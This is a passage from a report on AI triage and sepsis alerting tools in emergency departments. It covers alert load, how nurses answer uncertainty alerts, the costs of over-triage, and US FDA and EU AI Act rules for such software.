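The number of unwelcome alerts may have gone up. There were 2,539 alerts in the 20 months before the change and 1,978 in the 8 months after it, or about 127 and 247 a month. On these figures, "no infection suspected" replies rose from between 32 and 38 a month to between 44 and 54. This calculation is uncertain because Boussina and colleagues counted 235 alerts a month in the first five months of COMPOSER's use, far above the 127 average. Either alerts became much rarer afterwards or the two teams counted them differently. If the monthly increase is real, staff had more alerts to answer, although a smaller share seemed wrong.

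### A triage tool that always recommends a level

The triage tool that Levin and colleagues describe is more relevant to this report than COMPOSER because nurses see its recommendation when they assign an acuity level. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, Taylor and colleagues compared about 175,000 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States in the six months before and after each department began using the tool.

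The main change was a shift towards less urgent levels. According to Levin and colleagues, who reused the data for an economic analysis, the share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The share in levels 1 and 2 therefore fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. The median stay in the department fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292, and about 16 minutes of that reduction remained after adjustment for other changes. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits.

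Taylor and colleagues found that nurses with the tool identified a larger share of the patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care, and that critically ill patients reached intensive care more than two hours sooner. The nurses therefore seem to have separated high-risk from low-risk patients better, rather than just lowering everyone's urgency, which would have been dangerous for seriously ill patients. But this was another before-and-after study, and it did not follow patients after they left the emergency department. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, lists under-triage among the remaining risks of such tools and notes that few studies measured whether clinicians accepted them.

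Jikguard's news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) quotes Taylor and colleagues' findings that nurses who often agreed with the tool generally performed better than the tool alone, while nurses who seldom agreed performed worse than it. Taylor and colleagues warn that the nurses who often agreed may simply have been better at triage, so the findings do not show that nurses should agree more. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would perform exactly as well as the tool, so the nurses who outperformed it must have been right more often than the tool when they disagreed. Pressing them to agree in every case would have removed that advantage.

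Levin and colleagues describe no confidence figure, range of levels or option to abstain in the tool, so the study provides no evidence for or against displaying uncertainty. The reasons given with each recommendation could sometimes reveal bad data by accident. If the tool recommended level 2 for the invented patient because her oxygen saturation was 84%, a nurse who had noticed the poor trace would know that the recommendation depended on a doubtful reading. But if a false value made a patient seem well, the explanation would look reassuring and nobody would have reason to question it.

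### Alert load

The San Diego nurses may have answered so many of their alerts partly because they received few. They received 235 a month, or 1.65 each. The two hospitals had about 100,000 visits a year, so roughly 2.8% of visits produced an alert. Replies stayed consistent over the five months, with no sign of alert fatigue, but fatigue had little chance to develop at fewer than two alerts per nurse a month.

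The full override rate is higher than the 5.9% of alerts that received no reply. The commentary on COMPOSER describes that 5.9% as the share that nurses dismissed, but nurses also dismiss an alert when they reply "no infection suspected". If 25–30% of replies were of that kind in these months, as in the later abstract, clinicians overrode about a third of the alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since most alerts in the earlier tests were false. A high override rate can mean that staff have stopped paying attention to alerts, or that they are reading them and rejecting the false ones.

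Other sepsis systems have given staff more reason to stop responding to alerts. Shashikumar and colleagues (2025) cite evaluations in which the widely used Epic sepsis score had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. This means that about seven of every eight alerts were false, and the score missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Boussina and colleagues link such false alerts to fatigue and mistrust. These figures measure how often an alert needs no action, but measuring fatigue requires following the same staff to see whether they respond less as alerts accumulate. There is no single override rate to rely on. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review whose outcomes included adherence to alerts, found the studies too different to combine.

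Notifying nurses each time a model abstains would add to their workload. Abdulai and colleagues' disposition model returned "don't know" for 4.9% of patients at its lower confidence setting and 34.5% at its higher one. The table applies these rates and COMPOSER's to a department with 200 arrivals a day. The last column assumes that a nurse needs three minutes for each message.

| Message | Rate | Messages a day | Nurse time a day |
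|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER risk alert | 2.8% of visits | 6 | 17 minutes |
| "Don't know", 60% confidence | 4.9% of visits | 10 | 29 minutes |
| "Don't know", 90% confidence | 34.5% of visits | 69 | 3.5 hours |

Three minutes is enough to repeat a pulse and an oxygen reading, but not to find a senior doctor and discuss the patient. If each message took ten minutes, the 90% setting would need 11.5 hours of staff time a day. Arrivals would also be uneven, so messages would be most frequent when the department was busiest and each review delayed other patients most.

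Most of the 69 messages would also be about patients the model would have classified correctly. With the admission rates assumed earlier (30% of all patients and half of those handed back), about 31% of the withheld predictions, or 21 of the 69, would have been wrong. A positive predictive value of 31% is above the 20% that clinicians wanted from the wrong-blood detector, but this message would appear for every third patient, so nurses might reasonably start to treat "don't know" as a normal result.

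Sending a message for every indeterminate hour would be worse. Emergency patients in San Diego's test data had about eight hours of predictions each on average, so 200 arrivals a day would produce about 1,640 patient-hours. If COMPOSER labelled 15% of them indeterminate, staff would receive about 245 messages a day, or ten an hour. Sending one message per patient would reduce the number, as would a silencing period like the one COMPOSER uses for its risk alerts. But with silencing, a nurse who dismissed "temperature missing" because she was about to take it might get no reminder for eight hours if an emergency called her away. A note on the patient's chart would stay visible without interrupting anyone a second time.

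A department's total alert count can also hide how many alerts each staff member receives. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that a system called Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital identified an average of 14 patients a day who met the criteria for sepsis and 7 more at high risk. A whole department may be able to manage 21 such patients a day, but they could overwhelm a single triage nurse. San Diego's rate was 1.65 alerts per nurse per month because about 140 nurses shared them. If those nurses had received a "don't know" for 34.5% of visits, each would have had about 20 a month, twelve times as many. In most departments only a few nurses do triage on any shift, so far fewer people would share the alerts at that stage.

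## How staff should respond to an alert

Most triage assessments should take only two to five minutes, according to the *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024), the Australian Government Department of Health and Aged Care's training manual for triage nurses. Counting the pulse again, moving the oxygen clip and taking a temperature could add about three minutes. Nurses therefore need a short sequence of actions for responding to an uncertainty alert, and they must be free to abandon it if the patient is plainly ill.

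### Nine steps and their basis

| Step | What the nurse does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks at the patient and treats any immediate danger | Triage guidance |
| 2 | Confirms the patient's identity | Laboratory practice |
| 3 | Repeats the doubtful measurement by another method | Triage guidance for repeating it, inference for changing the method |
| 4 | Obtains the missing item | Triage guidance |
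| 5 | Assigns a level from the triage scale without the model | Indirect evidence from experiments |
| 6 | Chooses the more urgent level if doubt remains | Inference from narrower triage rules |
| 7 | Escalates to a named clinician | Triage guidance for escalating, inference for naming the person |
| 8 | Sets a time to reassess | Triage guidance |
| 9 | Records what she found | Triage guidance, with some inference about the details |

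The order of the steps is also an inference. Actions that could save a life within minutes come first, followed by quick checks that may resolve the uncertainty.

A nurse who receives an alert should look at the patient. The Emergency Nurses Association considers looking, listening and feeling the quickest way to judge whether a patient is stable. Colour, sweating, effort of breathing and pulse may be enough to show that a patient needs lifesaving treatment, and measuring a full set of vital signs should not delay it. The Australian manual likewise advises nurses to stop the assessment and assign a category as soon as they see a need for urgent treatment. Software has to let the nurse move a patient before she has entered a temperature, because requiring the entry first can dangerously delay treatment.

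Staff should compare the patient's name and date of birth with the record. Laboratory staff follow up a delta-check alert partly to rule out a mislabelled tube. The equivalent mistakes in triage would be typing in another patient's chart or reading a monitor still assigned to the previous patient. These mistakes are probably rare, but the check takes only seconds. Repeating the measurements would not reveal the error, because the nurse could measure everything correctly and still enter the results under the wrong name.

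**The nurse should repeat the measurement.** An oxygen clip that has slipped will often give the same false reading twice, so the second reading should come from a different finger, an ear or another device. For a doubtful pulse, the nurse can count for a full minute and compare the result with a heart tracing. The Australian manual acknowledges that an accurate oxygen reading can be hard to get at triage, and lists other signs of breathing trouble, such as flared nostrils and the use of neck muscles. If two methods agree, the nurse can accept the result. If they still disagree after one careful repeat, she should treat the doubt as unresolved and move on.

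**Staff should obtain the missing item.** The Emergency Nurses Association wants a complete set of vital signs for every patient who doesn't already qualify for level 1 or 2. The Australian manual advises nurses to collect only what they need for the triage decision. Both rules call for taking the invented patient's temperature. Fever with signs of lethargy is enough for category 2 on the Australian scale, so the reading could change her category. A normal reading would be less informative, since up to 20% of people with sepsis have a low temperature.

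**The nurse should first assign a level without the model.** In the experiments described earlier, wrong predictions misled people, and clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more treatments when the software withheld a prediction but still displayed others. Hiding all of the model's output until the nurse has chosen a level should protect her judgement, though none of the experiments tested this in triage. She can then compare her level with a new prediction based on the corrected data, which is worthwhile because nurses also make errors when they triage unaided. The Emergency Nurses Association cites a study in which nurses were only about 43% accurate at the step that identifies high-risk patients.

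If the software abstains and no value is doubtful or missing, the nurse has nothing to remeasure and can go straight to the triage scale. She should not take the abstention as a sign that the patient is well.

The Emergency Nurses Association expects the triage nurse to tell the charge nurse or treatment staff immediately about a level 2 patient. If an alert shows "senior review" without naming anyone, the nurse could be left searching for a free doctor. A rota linked to the software could supply a name and a backup contact. The nurse's message should include the doubtful value, the result of the recheck and the decision she needs. Otherwise her colleague may repeat her work.

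**Staff should set a time to reassess the patient.** The Australian scale sets maximum waits of 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes for categories 2 to 5. The manual advises reassessing patients regularly, particularly once they have waited longer than the maximum, and making a new triage decision if a patient's condition changes or new information affects the category. Hospitals that use the ESI have to set their own intervals. The software could show an unresolved alert again at the chosen time, which would be safer than silencing it for eight hours.

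**The nurse should record what she found.** The Australian manual requires the record to contain enough information to support the triage category. After an alert, that should include both readings, how and when staff took them, the result of the recheck and the name of anyone the nurse contacted. If she deletes the incorrect reading, nobody can later tell why the alert appeared. The hospital also needs these records to calculate how many of its alerts were right.

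### Handbook rules for doubtful cases

*Emergency Severity Index, Version 4* (Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, 2005) advised nurses to consider moving a patient up to level 2 if any vital sign exceeded its limit. In the current version, the Emergency Nurses Association recommends reassessing the patient first, and raising a level 3 patient to level 2 only if the abnormal readings persist. The recheck makes the newer version better suited to doubtful data.

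The handbook's examples show that the limits leave room for judgement:

- A 57-year-old with a cough has a saturation of 90% and takes 26 breaths a minute. The nurse should move this patient up to level 2.
- A 34-year-old with abdominal pain and vomiting has a pulse of 102, just above the limit of 100, and otherwise acceptable vital signs. She stays in level 3.
- A 72-year-old with chronic lung disease has an infected cat bite and a saturation of 91%, which is normal for her. It is tempting to blame her lungs for her fast pulse and breathing too, but she takes steroids that can hide an infection, so she should be in level 2.

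Under the handbook's rule for confusion, if nobody knows whether a patient's confusion is usual, the nurse should assume it is new and assign level 2. The ESI's four steps do not include a general rule to choose the more urgent level whenever something is unknown. The Australian Government Department of Health and Aged Care advises nurses to base the category on the patient's most urgent clinical feature, but this does not settle whether a doubtful reading counts as a feature.

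The two scales also differ on a slow pulse. The Australian manual puts an adult pulse below 50 in category 2, whereas the ESI's list of high-risk vital signs has no lower limit for pulse. If the invented patient's pulse really is 46, an Australian nurse has a rule to follow, but an American nurse has to decide whether it makes the patient high-risk.

Staff should take particular care with pulse and breathing rate when they recheck a patient. In an Iranian study cited by the Emergency Nurses Association, 97.8% of the 551 patients whom staff moved from level 3 to level 2 had a raised pulse or breathing rate. A falsely normal value for either could easily keep a patient in level 3.

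If the patient looks stable, it's better to spend three minutes on the recheck before choosing a level. Under the ESI, a nurse should change an assigned level only if the patient's condition changes before a clinician sees the patient, and then only to a more urgent level. A nurse who assigns level 2 because of a false saturation reading therefore has no approved way to lower it when the next reading is normal.

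### The invented patient, twice

Suppose the nurse sees an alert for the 74-year-old woman who "feels weak". It lists a monitor pulse of 46, a hand-counted pulse of 92, a saturation of 84% on a poor trace and a missing temperature. The woman is awake and speaking, and the name on the record is hers. The table shows two possible results of the recheck.

| | Monitor wrong | Monitor right |
|---|---|---|
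| Pulse, counted for a full minute | 92 | 46 |
| Pulse on a heart tracing | 92 | 46 |
| Saturation at a new site, clean trace | 96% | 84% |
| Temperature | 37.0 °C | 38.4 °C |
| Breathing | Comfortable | Fast and laboured |
| ESI level | 3 | 1 |
| Next action | Prompt reading of the heart tracing, reassessment within 30 minutes | Immediate treatment |

If the monitor was wrong, the two false readings probably came from the badly placed clip. The nurse asks about new confusion, severe pain and beta blockers and finds none. The woman will need blood tests and a heart tracing, which count as two resources, and none of her corrected vital signs passes an ESI limit, so she is placed in level 3.

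The data problem is solved, but nobody yet knows why the patient feels weak. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that heart problems can cause weakness without chest pain, and advises staff to watch for this particularly in women. The nurse therefore asks a named doctor to read the tracing promptly. The 30-minute limit comes from category 3 on the Australian scale. The nurse records the false readings, replaces the clip, and then has the software make a new prediction. If it recommends level 2, she should check which inputs influenced the recommendation before accepting or rejecting it.

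If the monitor was right, the nurse's first count was wrong. She could have counted 23 beats in 30 seconds and multiplied by four, as if she had counted for 15 seconds, which gives 92 instead of the true rate of 46. A mistake by either the monitor or the nurse could therefore explain why one reading is exactly half the other. If the nurse made the mistake, software that always trusted the hand count would have made the patient look safer than she was.

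The woman's laboured breathing and 84% saturation match one of the ESI's level 1 examples described earlier, unless that saturation is normal for her. The nurse calls for help and moves her to a treatment room. If the laboured breathing had been immediately obvious, the nurse should have done this before repeating any measurement, and the treatment team could have resolved the difference between the two pulse readings.

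Level 2 would be the minimum if this woman had the same readings but were breathing comfortably. The handbook's patient with a cough was in level 2 with a saturation of 90%, and this woman's saturation is lower.

The recheck could also show that the pulse of 46 is correct but the saturation reading is false. The nurse should check each value separately and not assume that the monitor's readings are all right or all wrong. If she can't tell whether the pulse reading is correct, she should ask whether a true pulse of 46 would change the triage level. On the Australian scale it would, so she should use category 2 until a heart tracing is available.

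### The cost of always choosing the more urgent level

A hospital could move every patient with an unresolved alert to level 2, or skip the recheck and move every flagged patient. The Australian Government Department of Health and Aged Care warns that over-triage puts other waiting patients at risk but gives no figures. A simple calculation shows how quickly this risk can grow.

In Sax and colleagues' study, nurses assigned triage level 1 or 2 at about 18% of visits, which would be 36 patients a day in a department with 200 arrivals. Abdulai and colleagues' disposition model abstained for 4.9% or 34.5% of patients. If the triage software abstained at the same rates and 18% of those patients were already in the top two levels, upgrading the rest would add about 8 patients a day to those levels at the lower rate and 57 at the higher one.

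Suppose one team starts treatment for patients in the top two levels and can take an average of five an hour. If arrivals and treatment times vary randomly, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait in hours:

wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Here λ is the number of patients who arrive per hour and μ is the number the team can take per hour.

| Policy | Patients in levels 1 and 2 per day | Average wait |
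|---|---|---|
| No automatic upgrades | 36 | 5 minutes |
| Upgrade all flagged patients, 4.9% flagged | 44 | 7 minutes |
| Upgrade all flagged patients, 34.5% flagged | 93 | 41 minutes |

The wait increases steeply as the team approaches its limit. At the higher rate, the 36 patients who were already in the top two levels would wait about eight times as long as before. Real departments share staff between queues and would see level 1 patients first, so these waiting times are only illustrative.

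The benefit of upgrading flagged patients depends on how ill they are. In Sax and colleagues' study, about 1.3% of patients outside the top two levels needed a critical intervention. If flagged patients have the same risk, the department would have to upgrade about 77 of them to include one who needs such an intervention. If their risk is three times as high, the number falls to about 26. If a missed emergency is 20 times worse than over-triage, as assumed earlier, an upgrade is worthwhile only when the risk is above 4.8%, or about one patient in 21. Both risks are below that threshold, and the longer queue makes upgrading even less worthwhile.

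A narrower rule is more defensible. The nurse chooses the more urgent level only if the doubt remains after a recheck and the worse value, if true, would justify that level. This excludes patients whose alert was about a detail that could not change the decision and those whose second reading was clearly normal.

Nurses should follow the rule even when the department is full. Both handbooks require them to ignore crowding when they choose a triage level, and the Emergency Nurses Association describes pressure from colleagues to downgrade patients as dangerous but not uncommon. Gilboy and colleagues described a high-risk patient as one "you would put in your last open bed". The current handbook removed questions at this step because nurses had started to choose levels according to the beds available. Managers can take crowding into account beforehand, when they decide how often the software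 should send alerts.

A blanket upgrade could also correct experienced nurses' errors but add to those of less experienced nurses. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which experienced nurses tended to under-triage patients and less experienced nurses tended to over-triage them.

### What staff want an alert to include

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what staff find useful in a related system. It reports interviews with 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore about software that sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. The software displayed a heat map of suspicious areas and a table of findings. A radiologist still reviewed every X-ray, and the clinic could recall a patient if the software and the doctor had missed something.

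The doctors wanted to know how accurate the software was and what standard its developers had compared it with. A briefing on its sensitivity reassured some of them. They found the heat map helpful when it marked one area but confusing when it marked many. They also disliked that the software could not compare an X-ray with earlier ones, so a pneumonia that was clearing up still appeared simply as abnormal. Some missed being able to discuss a case, as they could with a radiologist.

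Another complaint was that the software labelled too many X-rays abnormal. The clinic had lowered the threshold to miss fewer abnormalities, which gave a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7% in a local test. In use, the software labelled 410 of 587 X-rays (69.8%) as abnormal. If its sensitivity and specificity were the same as in the test, about 64% of the X-rays were truly abnormal. But Kuang and colleagues note that many X-rays in primary care show nothing important, so the software was probably less specific in practice than in the test. When the software labelled an X-ray abnormal, doctors often waited for the radiologist.

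These primary care doctors were talking about images, so triage nurses may have different preferences. The doctors had also all used the software at least once, and some of the researchers worked at the same clinic. Still, several of the things they wanted have equivalents in triage. For example, an alert could read, "Monitor pulse 46, counted pulse 92. Count again for a full minute." Including the patient's usual oxygen saturation would also help, because the ESI's examples treat a low value differently if it is normal for the patient. The software's overall accuracy is better covered in training than in every alert.

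A broader review of 140 studies, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, suggests caution about adding more explanation. Fifty-three of the studies dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. These features improved understanding or accuracy in 38 of the 53, but in 22, some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. Some studies found both effects, and the features included heat maps and worked examples as well as confidence scores, so the counts don't show how often an uncertainty display alone helps. Only 20 of the 140 studies concerned screening or triage.

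### US rules on missing data and urgent decisions

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates much clinical software as a medical device. Decision support software is exempt if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must work with ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision without directing it, and allow the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

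FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. For the last criterion, FDA recommends that software show the professional relevant facts about the patient and what is unknown, including "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". In one example, software suggests treatments for kidney failure and indicates whether the record lacked any expected information. In another, software uses the daily step counts of patients with lung disease and reports days with no data or highly variable measurements. FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the user.

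The guidance does not require triage software to warn staff about bad data. It is not binding, and the recommendation describes one way for software to qualify for the exemption. FDA also considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the same criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its advice. A triage tool that recommends how soon to treat a patient will therefore probably count as a device even if it reports every missing value. The guidance does not set out which requirements such a tool would then have to meet.

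FDA's examples of devices include:

- an alarm that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's information
- software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings
- an algorithm that recommends whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre.

The hourly readings count as a pattern, but routine vital signs from a single visit generally do not. COMPOSER closely resembles the first example. None of the examples is a simple data check, such as "temperature not recorded", or a tool that assigns triage levels in an emergency department.

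FDA justifies its position partly by citing automation bias, which it expects to increase when people have to act quickly. FDA's definition of this bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, which is the risk when a model abstains without alerting staff. However, a nurse can check a doubtful input, for example by recounting a pulse, in a minute, which is not enough time to review how the model works or assess the studies behind it.

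*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, explains that FDA moved its limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach. FDA still did not define when a decision is time-critical. Choosing between triage levels 1 and 2 surely qualifies, but a tool that only helped to separate level 4 from level 5 would be harder to classify.

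### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use. As Strong and colleagues describe, the Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight that lets people monitor them effectively and intervene.

Article 13 requires the provider to give the hospital instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, the input data it needs. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is not working properly, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or override its output. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

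An uncertainty alert could help a provider and a hospital meet these duties, but the articles do not specifically require one each time a prediction is unreliable. A system that withheld predictions without telling the nurse would be harder to defend, because she can't oversee a decision she doesn't know about. An alert alone would not be enough if the hospital gave her no time to repeat a measurement or no authority to choose a different triage level.

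The high-risk duties were due to apply to triage systems from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an EU amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, which can include medical devices. Triage software may belong to both groups, so a hospital buying it should ask the supplier which date it is working towards.
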